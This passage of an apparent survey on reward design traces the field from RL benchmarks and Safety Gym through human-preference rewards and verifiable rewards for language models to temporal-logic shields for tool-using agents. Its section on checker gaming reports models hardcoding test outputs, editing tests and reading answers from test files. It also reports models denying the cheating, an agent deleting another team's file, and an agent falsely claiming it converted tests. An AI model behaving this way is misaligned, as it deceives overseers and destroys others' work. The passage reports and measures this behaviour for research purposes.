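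The history of Meta-World shows how little attention a benchmark's reward can get. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains in an appendix that the benchmark's maintainers rewrote many of the original rewards after users reported problems with them. The old reward for picking up and placing an object reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10. Later papers compared success rates across the two versions without allowing for the change. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues reran three methods with both sets of rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent on a set of ten tasks.

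| Method | Published figure | Rerun with old rewards | Rerun with new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published figures, Soft Modularization trails the other two methods by about 14 and 17 points, but it comes out slightly ahead when all three train on the new rewards. PaCo's success rate almost triples when only the reward changes, so in this case the reward mattered at least as much as the algorithm. McLean and colleagues partly blame the habit of copying scores from earlier papers, and they now offer both sets of rewards, clearly labeled. They also suggest that future benchmarks include tasks with several stages, such as picking up one object and then pushing another. Reward machines were designed for tasks like this, but McLean and colleagues propose "well-calibrated composite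 rewards".

Benchmarks can explain why a method that improves how goals are specified attracts little notice, but they did not create the preference for numerical rewards, which were standard well before 2012. The planning competition that Thiébaux and colleagues entered included no problems with history-dependent rewards, so a field's test problems may reflect what most of its members already work on.

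### Safety Gym and the choice of numerical costs

In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released a benchmark for safety, which shows that a leading laboratory was willing to measure more than reward. Its developers wrote in the announcement, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), that researchers had not yet agreed on a formalism for safe learning. They chose constrained reinforcement learning. The agent has a reward function and, separately, a cost function c, and it looks for the policy π that solves

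maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost, and the designer sets the limit d.

OpenAI explained the advantage of constraints with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose each trip earns 10, and the car can complete 12 trips a day with 3 collisions by driving recklessly, or 8 trips with none by driving carefully. If the fine is 10, reckless driving earns 90 and careful driving 80, so the agent learns to drive recklessly. Careful driving earns more only if the fine is above about 13.3, a number the designer is unlikely to know in advance. With a constraint, the designer instead states an acceptable number of collisions, and an algorithm called a Lagrangian method raises the fine until the agent stays within that limit.

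Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a simple one that moves on a plane, a car and a four-legged "Doggo". The task is to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Dangerous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins" stand in the way, and their layout changes in every episode. There are 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. At each step the cost is 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25.

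Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without an adjustable penalty. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam had helped develop two years earlier. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, relative to ordinary PPO.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
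| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The adjustable penalties kept costs close to the limit but reduced the reward by at least two thirds. CPO did worse at meeting the limit, contrary to the earlier findings. Without constraints, the Doggo robot could learn to walk, but with an adjustable penalty it earned at most 5 per cent of PPO's reward.

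A limit of this kind is much weaker than a rule such as G ¬hazard. An agent may spend 25 steps in every 1,000 inside a dangerous area and still comply. It also complies if it has no unsafe steps in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half, because the limit applies to the average. The agent also has to do unsafe things to learn that they are unsafe. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and suggest that methods with a model of the environment might reduce it. Shields are one such method, but Ray and colleagues cite no work on them or on temporal logic, although the paper that introduced shields to reinforcement learning had appeared at a major conference the year before. Their paper therefore contains no comparison that would count against shields.

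There were still good practical reasons to use cost functions. They need no model of the environment and work with large neural networks. Every rule in Safety Gym also has the form "avoid this", so a temporal formula would have added only the demand for perfect compliance to what a cost of 0 or 1 could already express.

Ray and colleagues had to defend even this modest kind of specification. Much AI safety research at the time aimed to learn goals from human data, on the grounds that hand-written specifications leave out dangers or reward the wrong behaviour. They replied that people could also teach an agent its cost function, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" would carry over from one task to another. The criticism and both replies apply equally to formulas. The criticism may have discouraged formal specification among safety researchers more than any technical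 limit did, since it is an objection to writing goals by hand in any language.

Later work built on the numerical version. *GUARD* (2023) is a larger benchmark based partly on Safety Gym, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a "unified" benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Roy proposed constraints with yes-or-no costs as a more direct way for designers to specify behaviour. Researchers could now separate safety from reward using ready-made tasks, baseline results and code, without learning a formal logic.

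### How people write rewards

In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report this figure in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and test the effects of the practice using a task called Hungry Thirsty, set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger.

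A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest correct version gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

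One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 94,000 when it was 0.8. A designer who chose these rewards while using 0.8 would have found that they worked much less well at 0.99, a common setting. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

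The choice of algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers tested 107 reward functions with four algorithms, and most pairs of the resulting rankings were nearly unrelated. Over ten runs with each algorithm, one function averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs the gap was smaller but still large, at about 139,000 steps against 15,000. This is also a problem for benchmarks, because a reward tuned with one algorithm may favour that algorithm in every later comparison.

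Next, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried about four reward functions each. Only 14 people's final reward functions were correct for all positions of the food and water, so 53 per cent failed to specify the task. Of the 22 whose work allowed a test for overfitting, 15 had rejected a reward function that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than their final one. All but one participant were students and there was only one task, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, though the task was far simpler than most real ones.

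The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation is without considering how the ratings add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking, which earns up to 0.3 × 200 = 60 points per episode without eating. Giving a point for each visit to the coffee machine in the office task is the same error.

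This is good evidence that experts write numerical rewards badly, but weaker evidence that they need a formal language. A correct reward could be written in one line, and every algorithm offered to participants could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants mixed hints for the learner into the statement of the goal. Temporal logic would have kept the two apart. But "as many steps as possible" is a quantity, which a true-or-false formula does not express.

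Booth and colleagues suggest reward machines as a possible remedy, since their fixed structure might help people specify tasks correctly. They add that reward machines may lead designers to pick features by hand and are "thus taboo in RL". This passing remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that some mainstream researchers know about reward machines and avoid them on principle.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

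Driving has no official score, so researchers who train driving agents have to write their own rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on the subject. Eight of them described how the reward was designed, and in every case it was by trial and error. The researchers started with a weighted sum of several measurements and changed the weights or the measurements until the agent drove acceptably. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A car trained with such rewards may stay in its lane when it should move away from a pedestrian.

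Knox and colleagues then compared the total reward a car would receive for driving well until it crashed halfway to its destination with the total for never leaving its parking space. Nine papers gave enough information to calculate both totals, and in seven of them the drive that ended in a crash received the higher one.

The other two passed this test but tolerated far too much risk. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure this with an example in which a successful trip is worth 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. A car that crashes on 10 per cent of its trips averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours it over a parked car. The break-even point is one crash in six trips. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine papers and found that even the strictest reward would have accepted a car that crashed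 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

A temporal logic objective doesn't automatically do better. The obvious formula is F destination ∧ G ¬crash, which means that the car eventually reaches its destination and never crashes. A parked car never reaches its destination, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0, the same as for a car that always crashes. A car that arrives safely on 1 trip in 100 and crashes on the other 99 scores 0.01, so an agent that maximises this probability would drive that way rather than stay parked. To avoid this, the designer has to treat safety separately, with a shield or a limit on the probability of a crash.

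These papers also used weighted sums, even though no standard reward was available, so benchmarks can explain only part of the practice. Habit may have played a part, but a weighted sum also takes minutes to write, works with any standard algorithm and can include comfort, fuel and travel time as well as collisions.

More recent proposals for improving reward design keep the numerical reward. Muslimani and colleagues developed a score that measures how far a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of different outcomes, such as a safe trip, a parked car and a crash. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to this score led them to pick rewards that produced good policies 41 per cent more often. Practitioners can use the score without learning a new language, and the person ranking the outcomes needs no knowledge of reinforcement learning.

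### Rewards written by language models

Language models have since automated much of the trial and error. The best-known system is Eureka (Ma et al., 2024). It gives a language model a task description and the simulator's source code, and the model writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy with each one, keeps the reward whose policy does best on the task's official score, and reports to the model how each part of that reward changed during training. The model then writes a new batch.

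*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, puts Eureka and its successors into a common benchmark, BIRD. In one run on Meta-World's button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent.

None of the 14 methods BIRD covers uses temporal logic or automata. Some use similar ideas. RDA splits the task into a list of subtasks and uses a model that can interpret images to judge each one, while CARD checks whether a new reward ranks successful runs above failed ones before training on it. But the subtasks are written in ordinary language and the rewards in ordinary code. A likely reason is that code can read positions and forces directly from the simulator, and the search discards rewards that work badly, so no single reward needs to be guaranteed correct. Lack of ability doesn't explain the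 absence, since language models can also draft formulas and reward machines.

BIRD also gives researchers a way to compare methods for stating goals, which the older benchmarks lacked. Each method must produce a reward without access to the one that comes with the task, and the resulting policies are compared by the task's score. Researchers working on reward machines or temporal logic could test their methods in the same way.

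The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robotics tasks. Each method normally had five rounds of eight rewards, so one search trained 40 policies. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best overall, but most of the differences were too small to be clear. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only 4 clearly helped:

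- giving the model the last four turns of its conversation
- summarising the feedback
- judging each reward by task success
- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training.

Putting a list of subtasks in the prompt was not among them. This counts slightly against the idea that structure always helps, although a list in a prompt does much less than an automaton that tracks progress. The researchers also combined simple choices into two methods of their own, which ranked first and second.

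High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, with robots that flailed wildly as they moved. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much. There were only two raters and they knew the purpose of the study, but most people would agree that hopping backwards is not a normal way to walk.

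In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A formula could easily forbid this, since it needs only a force reading and a maximum value. Natural walking is much harder to put into a formula. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Formal rules would have prevented the excessive force but only part of the unnatural walking, and only if someone had thought of the rules beforehand.

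Automation also weakens one practical argument for formal specification, that it saves designers from repeatedly adjusting numbers. A language model can now make those adjustments, though this takes computing time. The argument about correctness remains, because the search still needs a score that reflects what people want, and a more powerful search is better at exploiting any flaw in that score.

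### The bitter lesson

In 2019 the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay arguing that general methods that make use of growing computing power have, in the long run, beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In chess, one of his examples, researchers spent years on programs that reflected how people understand the game, but the programs that won relied on massive search. Many researchers took the essay as a warning against building structure into an agent by hand.

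The essay's warning is about how a system finds a solution, while a formal specification defines what counts as one. The chess programs that won by search still had exact rules for checkmate. Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto makes a similar distinction, as Booth and colleagues note. It advises designers to use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how. The warning is still easy to extend to formal specification, which comes from a tradition of logic and hand-built models.

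By this standard, the bitter lesson applies more to many hand-written rewards than to a formula. A bonus for staying near the centre of the lane encodes a human idea about how to drive, while a formula for "reach the destination without a collision" leaves the method to the learning algorithm.

The lesson does apply to some parts of formal methods, those that contain human ideas about the solution. If a designer tells a warehouse robot to go through one of two corners, the robot may miss a better route that avoids both. The hierarchical version of reward machines has a similar weakness. Hand-written labelling functions for camera images are another example, because computer vision is one of the fields where learned features replaced hand-made ones. A shield also depends on a hand-built model of the environment, but its purpose is to guarantee safety rather than improve performance, so a learned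 system's higher score would not make it unnecessary.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* draws two lessons from the essay. Language models that search through many rewards can find better ones than people write, and searching over ways to run that search can improve it further. Both lessons favour computing power over intuition in writing the reward. But people supplied the task description and the way to judge the result for each search. The unnatural walkers came from a fault in how results were judged, which 40 more rounds of the same search would not have corrected.

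## Rewards for language models from human preferences and automatic checkers

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. The raters watching the simulated humanoid saw at once that hopping backwards was not a natural walk, although the benchmark's reward did not capture this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced a training method based on this ability, in which the reward comes from a neural network trained to predict human judgements. Language model developers adopted the method, and since 2024 they have combined it with rewards from automatic checkers such as test suites. These checkers have much in common with formal specification, but they draw little on reward machines or temporal logic.

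### Learning a reward from comparisons

In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The person could also call them equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, now usually called a reward model, learned to give each step a reward so that the preferred clip had the higher total. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

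exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the person chooses the first clip. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the network to make that choice more probable. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and the person compares new clips as the agent changes.

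The new clips were necessary. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model could capture just part of the goal. In *Pong*, an agent maximising such a reward sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the volleys went on for a long time.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the real reward function. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than the game's score because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In *Qbert*, the agent never got past the first level. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run. Making 5,000 comparisons took only about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with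 $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. A designer could write part of this goal as F(upside_down ∧ F upright), and a simulator can detect both conditions. But a robot that fell on its head and got up again would also satisfy the formula. The designer would have to foresee such failures and add a condition for each, whereas a person comparing clips picks the real backflip. However, the goal is then stored in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell by reading them which behaviour will score well.

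### Why "a helpful answer" is hard to specify formally

In 2022 OpenAI used human comparisons to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. People ranked alternative answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

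Formal specification was not a realistic alternative because it needs a labelling function, a program that detects which relevant facts are true. The office task needed only three such facts. If someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle, a program can easily detect whether the answer has fewer than 200 words or contains the word "ice". It can't easily detect whether the advice is correct, whether this reader will understand it, or whether a warning is missing. Helpfulness depends on facts like these, and the relevant ones change from question to question. It is also a matter of degree, so a true-or-false formula can't capture how one accurate answer is more useful than another, as a comparison does.

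Language models can now do some of this labelling themselves. In rubric-based training, a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria, such as "tells the reader when to see a doctor". This comes close to a vocabulary of basic facts, but the labels are noisy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one study, a weak judge of medical answers had a false-positive rate of 10.3 per cent and a false-negative rate of 6.8 per cent. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the base model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts, which suggests that the criteria left out something important.

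### Rewards from answer keys, tests and proof checkers

An ordinary program can check the results of some tasks. It compares a final answer with an answer key, runs code against a test suite, or verifies a mathematical proof, then returns 1 if the response passes and 0 if it doesn't. Using these scores as rewards is called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a term that comes from Tülu 3, a training recipe published in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the approach in January 2025 with its model R1.

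A training step begins with the model writing several responses to the same problem, which the checker then marks. The most common algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then makes responses with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so Aᵢ is 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. The update applies to the whole response, including reasoning steps that the checker never examined.

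If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the probability is 99.2 per cent. Rare rewards therefore make learning difficult here, as they do in the coffee task. The method works because the model has already learned a great deal from text.

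The gains can be large. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. In another of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82 to 75.85 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

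Some gains on older benchmarks should be treated with caution. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, it could also supply the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, so its earlier training data probably included many of them. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

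For proofs, the usual checker is Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning with Lean as the checker. In July 2024, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Newer work such as *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) still uses Lean for training.

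Gupta and Joshi write that most open reasoning models rely on verifiable rewards. The US standards agency NIST notes that developers of the most advanced models increasingly use reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

### Whether this is formal specification under another name

Like a formal specification, a test suite lets a program decide whether a run satisfies it. A reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a limited attempt also matches the reduction for tasks with a deadline. The match is closest with a proof checker, because a theorem in Lean is a statement in a formal language with exact semantics.

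A researcher in temporal logic could object that these rewards describe only the final result. They seldom require that one thing happen before another, or that something never happen along the way. An answer key is hardly a specification language, since it gives only one correct answer per question. Training also provides no guarantee about the model, because a reward of 1 means only that one response passed, and the next may be wrong. The method also doesn't work for tasks whose results no program can check.

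Reward machines provide no guarantee either once the policy is a neural network, which weakens the objection that checkers lack one. For many tasks, a user can also run the checker on each new output and discard any that fail, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions. This works for a proof or program that nobody has used yet, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

The absence of automata has a technical reason. The coffee agent needed the states u₀ and u₁ because it observed only its current position. A language model's input normally includes the whole text so far, so it already contains the history that a reward machine would have to track.

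The amount of work required probably mattered more. Teachers had already written answer keys, and programmers had already written tests for their own software. The checker reads text or code directly, so it needs no camera or image classifier. A robotics team that wants to use a temporal formula has to write the formula and then build the detectors. Mainstream developers therefore adopted exact specifications on a large scale once the specifications and labels took almost no extra work to obtain. Specifications of behaviour over time stayed marginal, and some reward hacking exploits their absence.

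### How models game their checkers

A checker can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong response, with probability ρ⁺, or reject a correct one, with probability ρ⁻. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong responses shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

As long as J is positive, training pushes in the right direction. In the study of Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. The model still reached 72.02 per cent, less than four points below its score with correct rewards. This tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent.

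Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In a controlled test with arithmetic problems, researchers gave the checker a flaw that made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound checker. GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts, so the model quickly learns a trick that works every time. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

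Many real flaws come from checking only part of the goal. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the task calls for a series of replacements, but the checker tests only the last one, so a response that gets the last right and the others wrong earns the full reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models were supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule assigned to examples. On up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

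Coding tasks give models more room to cheat. An agent can write a program that returns the expected outputs for the known tests, or it can edit the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a programming environment where both are easy. In that environment, a language model judge was highly effective at catching the clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

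The problem persists in stronger models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) described a larger study by the security company Dreadnode, with 22 models and 23 tasks. Under normal instructions, 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. Excluding these passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent. Strict instructions with a list of forbidden behaviours reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more.

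The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further details and results. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

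| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

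The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of models with similar rates means little. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that developers can greatly reduce cheating without formal methods. These rates come from finished models in Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they don't show how often the models gamed their checkers during training. They also can't be compared directly with Dreadnode's figures, which come from different tasks and earlier models.

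Misleading reports of success also occur in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

### Tests and proofs

A test suite checks only some of a program's possible inputs, so an incorrect program can pass it. A function that returns the larger of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible pairs of inputs. If the suite has a thousand tests, a program that stores the thousand expected answers in a table would pass. Gupta and Joshi report that models' scores on HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent when the number of tests was increased 80-fold. They also report that a program searching for wrong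 repairs that would pass the tests found one for 28.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

A proof can cover every pair of inputs. The specification would say that for all a and b,

max(a, b) ≥ a, max(a, b) ≥ b, and max(a, b) is equal to a or b.

The program with the table can't meet these conditions. But if the author forgets the last one, a useless program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, can be correctly proved to satisfy the other two.

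The main remaining weakness of proof checkers as a source of reward is that they do not check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal proofs that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true and others impossible to prove. Automatic translation into Lean adds further errors. One system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them had a precision of 84.5 per cent, so about 15 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong. Training with this system as the reward still worked about as well as training with an answer key, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 respectively over nine benchmarks.

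Proofs thus move the opportunity for cheating from the test cases to the statement being proved. This is progress because a reviewer can read three conditions but can't check 10¹⁹ cases. However, somebody has to write the conditions, and most software has tests but no formal specification. Language models can help write proofs about programs, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for this task, but a person still has to judge whether the conditions are right.

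### Temporal logic rules for agents that use tools

Test suites and proofs about the finished program do not forbid an agent from deleting another team's file while it works. Temporal logic can express such rules, and the obstacle to using it for helpful answers is much smaller here, because an agent acts by calling tools, for example to open a file or book a flight, and the surrounding software records each call by name. A basic fact such as "the agent called *book_flight*" can be read from that record without a judge or a camera.

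*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules on the order of an agent's tool calls. For example, a shop's customer service agent must confirm the customer's identity before it opens an order. Agent-C translates the rules into logic, and a solver checks each call before it runs. If a call would break a rule, the system makes the model generate a different call.

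The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline customer service. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. In these tests, the rules did not make the agents less useful. The 100 per cent covers only the rules the researchers wrote down, so agents could still break any rule they left out.

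Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, go further and use LTL itself. Their running example is a company manual for business travel, which requires employees to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. For a given route, the rules become

¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance

G(distance_small → G ¬book_flight)

F(train_booked ∨ flight_booked)

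The operator W, "weak until", works like "until" but also allows the second event never to happen. The last formula requires that a booking eventually succeed. Without it, an agent could satisfy the other formulas by doing nothing, like the drone that hovers forever.

One language model translates the manual into these formulas, so nobody has to write them by hand. Another writes example runs and marks each as allowed or forbidden. A program checks the formulas against the marked runs and sends disagreements back for correction. A program then computes a shield from the finished formulas by treating the task as a game between the agent and its environment, much as for the delivery drone. State explosion is less of a threat because the game tracks progress through the manual, not the physical world. When the shield blocks a call, it also suggests a permitted one.

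Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if all five attempts succeeded. On airline tasks, the shield raised the share of tasks solved from 34 to 61 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55 to 64 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23 to 26 per cent. On banking tasks, the much weaker Llama 3.1 improved from 0 to 76 per cent.

The labelling problem partly remains. Some tool replies and the traveller's request are in ordinary English, so MENTOR uses another language model to turn them into facts. In tests, unshielded agents often tried to book business class after inventing an urgent reason. The shield can block this only if the labelling model correctly reports that the request gave no such reason. The translation of the manual may also be wrong even if the formulas agree with the example runs.

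Formal contracts and shields are still rare for language-model agents. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues wrote that formal contracts had "not yet gained momentum" for such agents. Ten months later, Anand and colleagues described shields for them as a very recent interest. Most of the alternatives they list use a language model as judge or enforce hand-written rules without linear temporal logic. Both systems are research software, and neither paper reports a commercial deployment. Many simple rules also don't need temporal logic. For example, a developer can stop an agent from editing the tests by making the test files read-only.

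Agent-C and MENTOR act while the agent runs and do not change its training. Formal rules can also supply the training reward, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where a program turns executable rules into exact rewards for the outcome and the intermediate steps. The researchers weakened the checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version, while the exact rules scored every attempt. Training against one overly lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and a second lenient checker did more damage. Even the exact rules worked poorly as a training reward when they judged only the outcome, because those rewards levelled off within a few training steps and left the model little more to learn from.

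## Experiments on whether people can read and write temporal logic

A formula helps only if it means what its author intended. A 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues calls logical specifications "more intuitive and precise" than reward functions. They are precise because their semantics are exact, but only experiments with people can show whether they are intuitive, and for a long time almost nobody ran any. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as human-interpretable. Three cited research on human understanding, and none of the 25 tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

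### Reading and writing short formulas

Two researchers at Brown University heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They and two colleagues then spent two years testing how well people understand the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. In the first round, 90 students wrote and answered questions that showed where people had trouble. The researchers then put the most revealing questions to 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. People translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula.

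*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports later surveys that added other groups and questions about LTL on finite traces. The table shows the share of wrong answers, with the 2022 results in the first three rows.

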